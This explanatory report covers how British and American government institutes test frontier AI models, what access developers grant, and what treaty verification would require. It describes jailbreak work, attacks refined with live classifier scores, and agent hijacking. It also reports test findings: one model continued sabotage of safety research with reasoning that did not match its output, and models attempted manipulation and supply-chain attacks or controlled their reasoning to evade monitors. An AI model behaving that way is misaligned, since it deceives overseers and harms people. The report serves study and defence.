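# Government access to AI models for testing, and the access that treaty verification would need

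## What does access to an AI model consist of?

Access to an AI model means what its developer lets outsiders see, use or alter, and for how long. Since 2023, public institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere have tested advanced models, often before release, to find out whether the models could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Developers mostly take part voluntarily, and the access they give varies. It may include ordinary queries over a few days, versions without safeguards, or internal documents. Researchers have also proposed international treaties on AI, under which inspectors would need access to confirm that states and companies keep to agreed rules.

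### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests leading models before and after their release. Developers provide the models under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office.

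The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on the commercial potential of AI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It changed its name again in autumn 2026. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its tasks voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers frequently supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre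 had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, that it had no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research. Nobody is legally required to listen to CAISI, and Britain's AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### From training data to weights

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training gives them useful values. Training also produces a lot of material that an outsider could examine.

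The developer first assembles the training data, which consists of text, computer code and often images. Much of it comes from the internet, and the developer filters out duplicates and unwanted material and adds some synthetic text. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe a range of access to this data. At the low end, the developer shares a list of excluded topics and websites. Further along, it shares estimates of how much dual-use material (such as biology that serves both medicine and weapons) got past the filters. At the high end, it provides a full breakdown of the dataset and allows controlled searches inside it. As far as they could tell, no leading company had gone beyond the low end.

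Training code then feeds the data through the network in small portions. At each step the program compares the network's prediction of the next piece of text with the text that really follows, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The slopes of all the weights together form the gradient, and η is a step size that the developer chooses. Large numbers of chips in a data centre repeat the step for weeks or months. An outsider could read the code, the settings and the records of the computation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, lists logs of how a company allocated its computing power, records of training runs, hardware configurations, and a comparison of declared with logged computation.

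The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. A tester can put the same questions to an early checkpoint and a late one to see when an ability appeared. The training record consists of the checkpoints, the order of the data, the code version, the settings, the chips used and the time taken.

At the end of this stage, the weights are a set of files. Anyone who has them can run, alter and examine the model on their own machines. The model is not yet a finished product, because it has learned only to continue text. Further training on chosen data, called fine-tuning, teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some developers also keep a helpful-only version, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse.

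### The deployed system

The public uses the weights only as part of a larger system. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions. Surrounding software, known as scaffolding, may let it search the web or run programs. Safeguard classifiers, which are separate models, screen inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. An outsider's access to these parts could also vary. It could include the system prompt and the list of tools, the classifiers' error rates, their exact blocking thresholds, or the classifiers themselves.

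These layers complicate even a simple test. Suppose a tester asks for the steps of a cyberattack and receives a refusal. The model may be unable to give the steps, or it may be able to but refuse because of its fine-tuning or system prompt. A classifier may also have intercepted the answer. These cases can look identical to a tester who has only the public product. Testing a helpful-only version with the classifiers switched off makes it possible to begin telling them apart, so the version tested matters as much as the number of questions.

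### Black, grey and white boxes

The usual terms for depth of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI, and most later writers have followed its usage.

With black-box access, a tester sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, sometimes along with its written reasoning. The tester usually does this through an API, an interface to a model that runs on the developer's servers. For instance, the tester can set the model a hundred hacking exercises and count how many it completes. Black-box access can also go beyond the public product. Charnock and colleagues include checkpoints, helpful-only versions and the power to switch off classifiers, because the tester still sees only inputs and outputs.

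Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, commonly log-probabilities. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If a model gives a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 1% of the time, a tester who asks the question 100 times has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never seeing that answer. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the 1% from a single query. Sharing them is a risk for the developer, because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's architecture.

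White-box access is the full ability to inspect and alter a model's internal computations. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. By asking questions, the auditor may or may not find cases of pandering. White-box access also lets the auditor train a small classifier on the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer, to predict whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no such classifier succeeds, the model probably does not represent the distinction. That is better evidence against pandering than a run of harmless answers, but it is not proof, because a better classifier might have succeeded, and Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect. If a classifier does succeed, the auditor can erase the distinction from the activations and see whether the answers change.

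The boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access are blurred. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, place tests along a continuous scale. Attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards need only black-box access. Testing whether a particular document was in the training data needs grey-box access, and tracing a behaviour to particular circuits of neurons needs close to white-box access.

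Researchers disagree about how to classify fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access because it changes the weights. Charnock and colleagues call fine-tuning on a tester's own data grey-box, and reserve the white-box label for testers who can also write their own loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. Charnock and colleagues' classification fits practice better, because developers have offered ordinary customers fine-tuning through an interface that reveals nothing of the model's internals. But under this classification, two testers who both report "grey-box" access may have had quite different powers.

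### White-box work without a copy of the weights

A developer can allow deep inspection of a model without handing it over. A tester can write a program that reads activations, computes gradients or changes a layer, and send it to the developer's servers, which run it and return only the results. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access, meaning that the tester can run any white-box procedure but cannot copy the weights. In one version, the tester receives a mock model and mock data, develops tests on them without restriction, and then submits the finished tests to run on the real model.

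The other route is for testers to work in a secure room at the developer's premises, with full access inside the room and controls on what leaves it. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's in-person inspections of nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work in principle, but in early 2025 they considered it not yet feasible.

Even if the weight files stay on the developer's computers, a tester can work out the weights from some kinds of results. A typical layer multiplies its incoming activations, a list of numbers a, by a table of weights W, and passes on z = Wa. If the layer takes in n numbers, a tester who records both a and z for n suitably different inputs has enough equations to solve for W. A small sample of the weights, however, would be of very little use to a thief. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure by which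 a developer could object to a particular request and have someone rule on the objection. They concede that nobody has yet designed an interface that is at once comprehensive, flexible and secure. Charnock and colleagues noted in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private.

### Documents, code and staff

Much of what an outsider might want to know lies outside the model itself. Casper and colleagues coined the phrase "outside-the-box" access to cover source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, the results of the developer's own tests, and technical help from its staff. Some of this saves auditors work. Fine-tuning a large model takes carefully chosen settings, which a developer may have spent weeks or months finding, and auditors who have to rediscover them will get less done. Other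 material helps auditors decide what to test. If the developer has already tested its model thoroughly for help with chemistry, auditors can test something else. If it hired a narrow group of people to rate the model's answers, they can look for that group's biases.

Brundage and colleagues add the company itself to the list. The auditors they describe could interview engineers and board members, read minutes and approval emails, and ask managers for signed statements. This evidence can show whether a company followed its own safety procedure before a release, which querying the model would not reveal.

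### Three dimensions and three levels

A phrase like "pre-deployment access" is vague without details of what the access included. Charnock and colleagues divide access into model access (black, grey or white box), information about the model, and time. Their information category includes training data, the configuration of the deployed system, internal evaluations and safeguards. It overlaps with outside-the-box access but leaves out training code and interviews.

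One yardstick for the length of access is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers have often had far less. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, testers can run the tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed. The drawback of a longer period is that the developer may keep changing the model, so the version tested may differ from the one released to the public.

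More access on one dimension only partly makes up for less on another. Log-probabilities save time because they reduce the number of queries testers need. But a team with only four days can make little use of a large set of internal reports, and some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outside, even for a tester who has seen the whole dataset.

Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

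| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, written reasoning, classifiers on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the tester's data, log-probabilities, control over sampling, classifier responses | Adds non-public tool configurations and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
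| AL3 | Adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning with the tester's own loss function, full access to classifiers | Adds breakdown of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

They match the levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. AL1 would suit a minor update, AL2 a model with a marked jump in capability, and AL3 a release decision that depends on the result. They consider AL2 feasible for the companies today.

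The scheme is a proposal by researchers, based on what companies have made public and on one reading of a Code that can be read in other ways. AL1 is described as leaving too little time to design or rerun tests, yet it has the same 20-day minimum as AL2. Even the lowest level is more generous than the access given in some real tests, such as the week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scheme is best used as a common scale for comparing access arrangements.

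None of the three levels includes a copy of the model's weights, the training code or the chip logs. Charnock and colleagues did not need to include them, because they wrote for people who test what dangerous capabilities a given model has. Verifying compliance means checking that a party obeys an agreement, using evidence that does not rely on that party's word, and may involve models that the party never offered for testing. Brundage and colleagues grade audits, which for them include checking companies' claims, on four levels of assurance. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

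## What did the first joint tests receive, and for how long?

In 2023, before Britain had a testing institute, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of AI companies and got each to agree to give his government their latest models before release, according to TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety*. A month-old task force of officials would test the models for dangers.

### The undertakings at Bletchley Park

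The plan became more formal in November 2023, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The chair's statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the European Union and ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All of them agreed that it was important to bring governments and developers together. The UK government added in a press release that governments had accepted a role in making sure outsiders test advanced models, so that companies would no longer be solely responsible for judging the models' safety. The governments also hoped to build their own testing capacity and to share results with other countries where relevant.

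This wording commits nobody to a particular test. Sunak went further, announcing that governments and companies would test new models together before release and claiming that the companies at the summit had given Britain "privileged access" to their technology. UKTN (2023), a technology news site, found it unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Accounts also differed on who had joined. Infosecurity Magazine reported that eight developers had agreed to "deepen" the access they gave to future models, but its list omits xAI, which appears in the government's statement. Nobody published how many days the testers would get or which version of a model they would receive.

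### Access in 2024

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were soon asking AISI how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. By then AISI had access to at least one unreleased model, Google's Gemini Ultra. No policy prevented a company from releasing a model that AISI had found risky.

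In spring 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI early access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving AISI time to test it first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

AISI's own account from those months is vague but compatible with Politico's. Its chair wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) that the institute had tested a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies, but named neither the model nor the developer. AISI tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. That total is a poor measure of early access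 because AISI also tested models that were already public.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but little is public about the terms. The American and British institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI, mentioned their agreements with developers only briefly in the technical report on their first joint test. They wrote that the agreements would enable more extensive tests after a model's release, but did not explain how early a developer had to provide a model, for how long, or in what form.

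### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI first reported jointly on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024. They tested the model and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. Four weeks after the release, they published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a longer technical report.

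The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests. For comparison, they also tested the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

Many of the tasks required the model to act as well as answer questions. For these, the testers used scaffolding, software that turned the model into an agent, a system that can take a series of steps towards a goal. In each round, the software sent the model the task, a list of tools and a record of what had happened so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action. The software turned the proposal into a command, ran it on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and started the next round. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and, for hacking tasks, a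 program that helps reconstruct the code of compiled software.

With a set-up like this, a model can fail because of a bug in the testers' software. The institutes therefore began with separate practice tasks, because an agent tuned on the real tasks would get an inflated score. Staff read the results, looked for faults that might have held the model back, and adjusted the prompts and the virtual computers before running the full tests. Even so, the British institute had to repair its Python tool after running the full set of hacking tasks. Fixing that tool and one other fault raised the model's performance, which the institute took as a sign that further gains might be possible.

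In most of the hacking tasks, the agent had to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters, hidden in a target system. The British institute used 47 of these tasks, 32 of which it had developed privately, and counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The new model solved 90% of the tasks that experts had rated as suitable for a technical person without security training, against 82% for the best comparison model. Of the 14 tasks rated for someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, it solved 36%, against 29% (a difference of one task). The American institute used 40 public tasks, of which the new model solved 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model (also a difference of one task).

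On a few tasks that the model had failed, British staff gave it hints, or edited its output when it got stuck, to find out how much help it needed. In one difficult exercise, the model consistently found two of three security holes, but even with hints it showed no sign of being able to exploit the most important one. Such testing reveals more than a pass rate does, but an expert has to spend time on each task.

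In biology, the American institute tested the model with multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. The model did worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on tables. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. The British institute also worked on biology but did not publish its findings.

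The tests of safeguards gave the clearest results. When the American institute put harmful requests to the model directly, 98% of the answers received the lowest score for helpfulness. The institute then tried four jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. With each one, at least half of the answers scored four or five out of five. The British institute reused a jailbreak it had developed for the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without adjusting it for the new model. This jailbreak produced compliant answers to 77.8% of one set of harmful requests on the first attempt, and to 97.8% over five attempts.

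The institutes are less clear about which version they tested. In one place they identify it by the name customers use to call the released model. Elsewhere they describe it as a pre-deployment version and warn that an updated version might give different results. The American institute also had a helpful-only version, which it used to grade the answers to harmful requests because an ordinary model might have refused to. The institutes do not say whether they also ran the biology or hacking tests on that version.

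The testers wrote that their results "should not be interpreted as an indication of whether" a system is "safe or appropriate for release". They had measured capabilities and safeguards in a few narrow domains, and an assessment of risk would also need to consider many things outside the model.

### The joint test of o1

The second joint test followed within weeks. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested a version of OpenAI's o1 before its release on December 5. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. This time the institutes published no tests of safeguards, and they noted that the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public version.

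Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The cyber specialists read records of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the exercises were.

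The version that OpenAI supplied often had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, then ran all the tests. Problems remained, so they made further repairs using the practice tasks and ran all the tests again.

o1 solved 45% of the American institute's 40 hacking exercises, against 35% for the best comparison model. It solved every exercise that any of the other models had solved, plus three cryptography exercises that none of them had. It did worse than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the British institute's apprentice-level tasks (36% against 46%) and software engineering tasks (50% against 67%). One summary line in the technical report gives 46% for both models on the apprentice-level tasks, but the detailed results and the official summary give 36% for o1.

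These lower scores are hard to interpret. In one group of tasks, where the model had to notice that some of its tools might be broken, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. The new model may have been worse at this, or faults in the early version of o1 that the institutes tested may have lowered its score. The institutes acknowledged that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about any other version.

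OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) adds very little. It confirms that both institutes tested "a version of the o1 model" before deployment but omits their results.

### What the testers had, and what nobody mentioned

The two technical reports contain enough detail for a rough inventory.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries before release | Yes | Yes |
| Running the model as an agent with the testers' own tools | Yes | Yes |
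| Version tested | Pre-deployment version | Early version with faults and without all planned protections |
| Helpful-only version | Yes, for grading answers; no other use mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Log-probabilities, activations or gradients of the tested model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Developer's internal test results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
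| Training data, code or records | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Length of access | "Limited period", no number of days | "Limited period", no number of days |

Neither report records a request that Anthropic or OpenAI turned down, so "Not mentioned" in the table is not evidence of a refusal. The institutes also did some work that they did not publish. The British institute withheld its biology findings in both tests, and it could have fine-tuned a model for that work without the public knowing. Claude 3 is still the clearest public case of access not being granted.

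The British institute probably had no way to search Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data when it tested the model, although it never said so. It wanted to know whether the model had already seen the answers to the hacking tasks in training, and a search would have been a much more direct check than the one it used. It compared scores on public and private tasks, found slightly lower scores on the private ones, and called the comparison highly uncertain.

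In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written about a year after the institute began work, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that evaluators need helpful-only versions of models, the ability to switch safeguards off, and fine-tuning through an interface. It also wanted regular technical discussions with the developer's staff before and during testing, and the results of the developer's own tests so that it could calibrate its findings. AISI based this list on its experience but did not disclose which of these things it had already received, or from whom.

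Developers could fill some of these gaps. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google and other companies promised at an international summit in 2024 to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing their models. In 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. But as Fortune describes the promise, a company could keep it by naming the institute, without disclosing what the institute received or for how long.

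### How many days?

The institutes did not say how many days either joint test lasted. US AISI and UK AISI wrote of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the "limited period of testing means that real-world users will likely discover additional techniques". Those techniques might improve the model's performance or get around its safeguards more thoroughly than the testers had managed. UK AISI said that, given "time constraints and limitations", it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in its cyber tests.

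The length of access is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI had for less than a week in 2025. For other models, publication dates can be misleading. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI released its findings six days after the announcement. AISI may well have had the model before the announcement, so those six days don't show how long the test lasted.

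AISI's plans give some idea of what fits into a given number of days. The AI Security Institute divides its tests into three tiers:

- Light tests are automated. They take a few days to run, and one to two weeks once staff have checked the results and written a report.
- Standard tests add work by hand, such as adapting prompts to the model, developing new attacks and some probing by experts. They take one to two weeks.
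- Elevated tests add full-scale probing by experts and sometimes studies with human participants. They can take several weeks.

An alarming result at one tier is supposed to trigger testing at the next. AISI described this scheme as an ideal it was still working towards. By its estimates, less than a week is enough to run the light tests, but hardly enough to follow up on what they find. The 20 business days (four calendar weeks) in the European Code of Practice would allow time for standard tests and perhaps some elevated ones.

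AISI has only a short time to test a model, so it prepares before it receives one. It designs the experiments, has them reviewed, and drafts the report with the results left blank. Staff can then start testing as soon as they have access. But they can prepare only for dangers they have thought of. If the model does something unexpected, they need time to design a new test.

Computing time was probably not the main constraint in the joint tests. In the American institute's tests of Claude's skill at improving machine-learning programs, most attempts took less than four hours, and testers can usually run many attempts at once. Checking the results takes people longer. In the British institute's tests of safeguards, staff read at least 80 answers for each combination of model, question set and attack, to check whether the automatic grader had correctly labelled them compliant. The institute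 did not read the records of all the software tasks. It also said that some of those tasks had run fewer times than intended, and that it might have counted some technical failures as the model's.

### What a longer window would allow

A short test is better at finding weaknesses in safeguards than at ruling out dangerous abilities. One successful jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail, and the testers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet found several that worked without writing new ones for it. But when a model fails at a hacking task, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right prompt yet. The tester can become more confident only by trying other approaches, which takes time.

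The American institute tested o1 on 33 questions about cloning DNA and gave it software tools to help. The model scored below the human experts when it answered each question once, but matched them when the institute asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. Because of the cost, the institute did not repeat this with its 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences. More time for testing is therefore of limited use if the testers do not also have the money to run more tests.

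With more time and money, the institutes could also have tried more agents. The British institute used only one type of agent for its hacking tests in each exercise, and it noted that others might perform better. When it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it could also have tailored its jailbreaks to the new model. Testers could also run human uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a task with and without the model. Both institutes wanted such studies, because testers cannot tell from a high score on multiple-choice questions whether the model would help someone succeed in a laboratory. But these studies are very hard to fit into a few days, because they need participants, careful design and tasks that are safe to attempt.

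A developer can lengthen the testing window by giving access earlier, but then the testers may get an unfinished model, as they did with o1. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the one the developer will release. It considers it an open question how similar a proxy has to be.

The institutes could instead keep testing after release, as they planned to do with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could then observe the finished model under realistic conditions for as long as they liked. Their findings could still help the developer improve its safeguards, but would come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

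## How much have testers received beyond ordinary queries?

The reports on the institutes' 2024 tests leave out much of the access the institutes were given. On September 12, 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each supplied some of the missing detail by publishing an account of their work with AISI and its American counterpart, by then called CAISI. Both accounts are mainly about safeguards.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of work. Both institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI, starting in May 2025, tried to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks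 on a computer for its user. In a separate project in July, CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent.

The institutes confirmed this only in outline. In a short post, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said that both companies had given it in-depth access, including "non-public tooling and safeguard details". It left the specifics to the companies, as did NIST (2025). Most of the evidence therefore comes from the developers, who have little reason to list requests they turned down. Anthropic also does not separate what it gave CAISI from what it gave AISI.

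### Versions that do not refuse

Anthropic gave the institutes a range of versions, from unprotected models to models with every safeguard in place. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

Anthropic also supplied helpful-only versions, which testers used to measure the model's abilities and to score harmful answers more precisely. A jailbroken model may still give a vague or wrong answer, and testers can judge how much the safeguards held back by comparing that answer with one from a version that never refuses. OpenAI also gave AISI helpful-only versions, with "certain guardrails removed", but did not say which guardrails remained.

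Even a helpful-only version may not show everything a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, describes expert tests of Mythos 5's usefulness for biological weapons, some of them run by the consultancy Deloitte. These tests mostly used an earlier helpful-only version, which still showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. It expected the helpful-only version and the final model to have broadly similar abilities, but had not compared them directly. An institute that receives a helpful-only version has to trust such judgements or check them itself.

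### Prototypes and finished safeguards

Both companies gave testers prototypes of safeguards not yet in use. In each round of OpenAI's work with AISI, AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. Staff from OpenAI and AISI met about once a week from May until GPT-5's release in August, and OpenAI responded to AISI's results by building special configurations for it.

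AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most harmful requests instead of just one. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some were about how OpenAI had connected the parts of its product, which let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the configuration to close these gaps. It also corrected faults in how it enforced its policies, trained some classifiers further, and tested its monitoring system on a set of AISI's jailbreaks.

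Anthropic's testers found several kinds of weaknesses. False statements in a conversation could make an early classifier miss an attack, and Anthropic patched that flaw. Testers also disguised harmful requests in code or split them into innocent-looking pieces, and Anthropic improved its filters in response. One universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. The testers also built software that improved an attack step by step, turning a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

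AISI has also tested finished safeguards. In June 2026 it received the final launch version of the cyber safeguards for Fable 5, the general-release version of Anthropic's new model. In these safeguards, a small classifier called a probe checks the model's activations in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second model. The safeguards then use both the probe's and the second model's verdicts to determine whether to block it.

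AISI's staff found a jailbreak for single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI described these results as interim and was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic promised to keep improving the safeguards, but did not list any changes it made before the release in response to these findings.

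### Protections switched off

OpenAI let AISI test with certain protections turned off, so that AISI's staff could examine one part of the system at a time. It also disabled its usual bans on accounts that break its rules. Otherwise, the testers might have lost their accounts before they finished developing an attack.

Testing without bans makes results harder to interpret. Towards the end of the project, AISI could still find universal attacks on OpenAI's full moderation system, but only with sophisticated techniques, and it set off many warnings in the process. According to OpenAI, its usage monitoring would probably have flagged a real attacker who did the same, and the company would eventually have banned them. This is a reasonable point, though also convenient for OpenAI. A test without bans is good for finding flaws but gives little evidence of how often someone could exploit them unnoticed.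 To estimate that, testers would need to repeat the attack with bans turned on.

In July 2026 AISI tested Mythos 5 without its safety filters, alongside six other models. AISI ran 122 attempts over four days on copies of company networks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Investigators counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those attempts. Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which attempted supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other software depends on) against simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

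Anthropic gives a small number of approved partners Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. A government institute that tests Mythos 5 without safety classifiers therefore has much the same access as these partners. A helpful-only version goes further, because the developer has also removed the model's own tendency to refuse.

### Live classifier scores

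Anthropic gave the institutes direct access to its classifiers' scores. A classifier typically gives each piece of text a number and blocks it if the number is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two attempts score 0.95 and 0.60. An ordinary user would see two identical refusals, but a tester who can see the scores would know that the second attempt came much closer to getting through and could continue from there.

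Scores should be particularly useful for automated attacks, because software can make many small changes to an attack and keep those that lower the score. Anthropic says the scores helped testers refine their attacks and choose what to explore. It does not say which weaknesses they found this way, or whether their automated system used the scores.

OpenAI gave AISI comparable access. Its safety monitors are models that reason in writing about whether to flag a conversation, and AISI could read that reasoning. A tester can see from a score how close an attack came to succeeding, but the monitor's reasoning may also show what gave the attack away. OpenAI's account does not mention access to the reasoning of the model under test.

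### Documents about the safeguards

Anthropic gave testers details of how its safeguards fit together, a record of known weaknesses, internal reports, and its content policy, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. It said this information helped them choose promising targets instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses". OpenAI shared its internal guidance on biological misuse and details of its safeguards' design.

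CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how knowledge of a system can help even when testers attack the public product. Early access gave CAISI's staff an initial understanding of the system's architecture, and they later tested the released version. They found two security holes that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the holes with agent hijacking, or planting instructions that divert an agent from its user's task. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

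A real attacker would not normally have the documents, the monitor's reasoning or immunity from bans. OpenAI therefore says that some of what AISI found would be much harder for malicious users to find. But attackers can have other advantages, such as more time, and a company may not know what has leaked. So it makes sense to fix a weakness that testers found with inside help, even if their success is poor evidence of how easily an outsider would have found it.

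### The model's written reasoning

AISI had full access to the written reasoning of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview (the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026) and two Claude Opus models when it tested whether they would undermine AI safety research. Anthropic published AISI's own summary of these tests in the system card.

In one experiment, AISI gave each model a record of work in which the model had apparently already begun to sabotage a safety research project, and let it continue. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for each of the Opus models. In 69% of the cases where the record also contained reasoning, Mythos 5's reasoning did not match what it presented in its output, which AISI took as a sign of covert behaviour. A tester who saw only the outputs could have counted some of the sabotage but could not have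 compared the outputs with the reasoning.

Mythos 5 never compromised the research when AISI did not start the sabotage for it. AISI also warned that models might never encounter such a record in real use. It still considered the increase noteworthy, because a model might begin to misbehave for some other reason and then continue.

Before the release, AISI also studied the monitorability of Mythos 5's reasoning, meaning how well an observer can tell from it what the model is doing and why. Anthropic included the results in the system card. Anthropic itself found the reasoning denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon.

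OpenAI reported a clearer decline for its own flagship. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that asked models to control how they wrote their reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning was also shorter, more often almost empty, and less likely to contain incriminating information.

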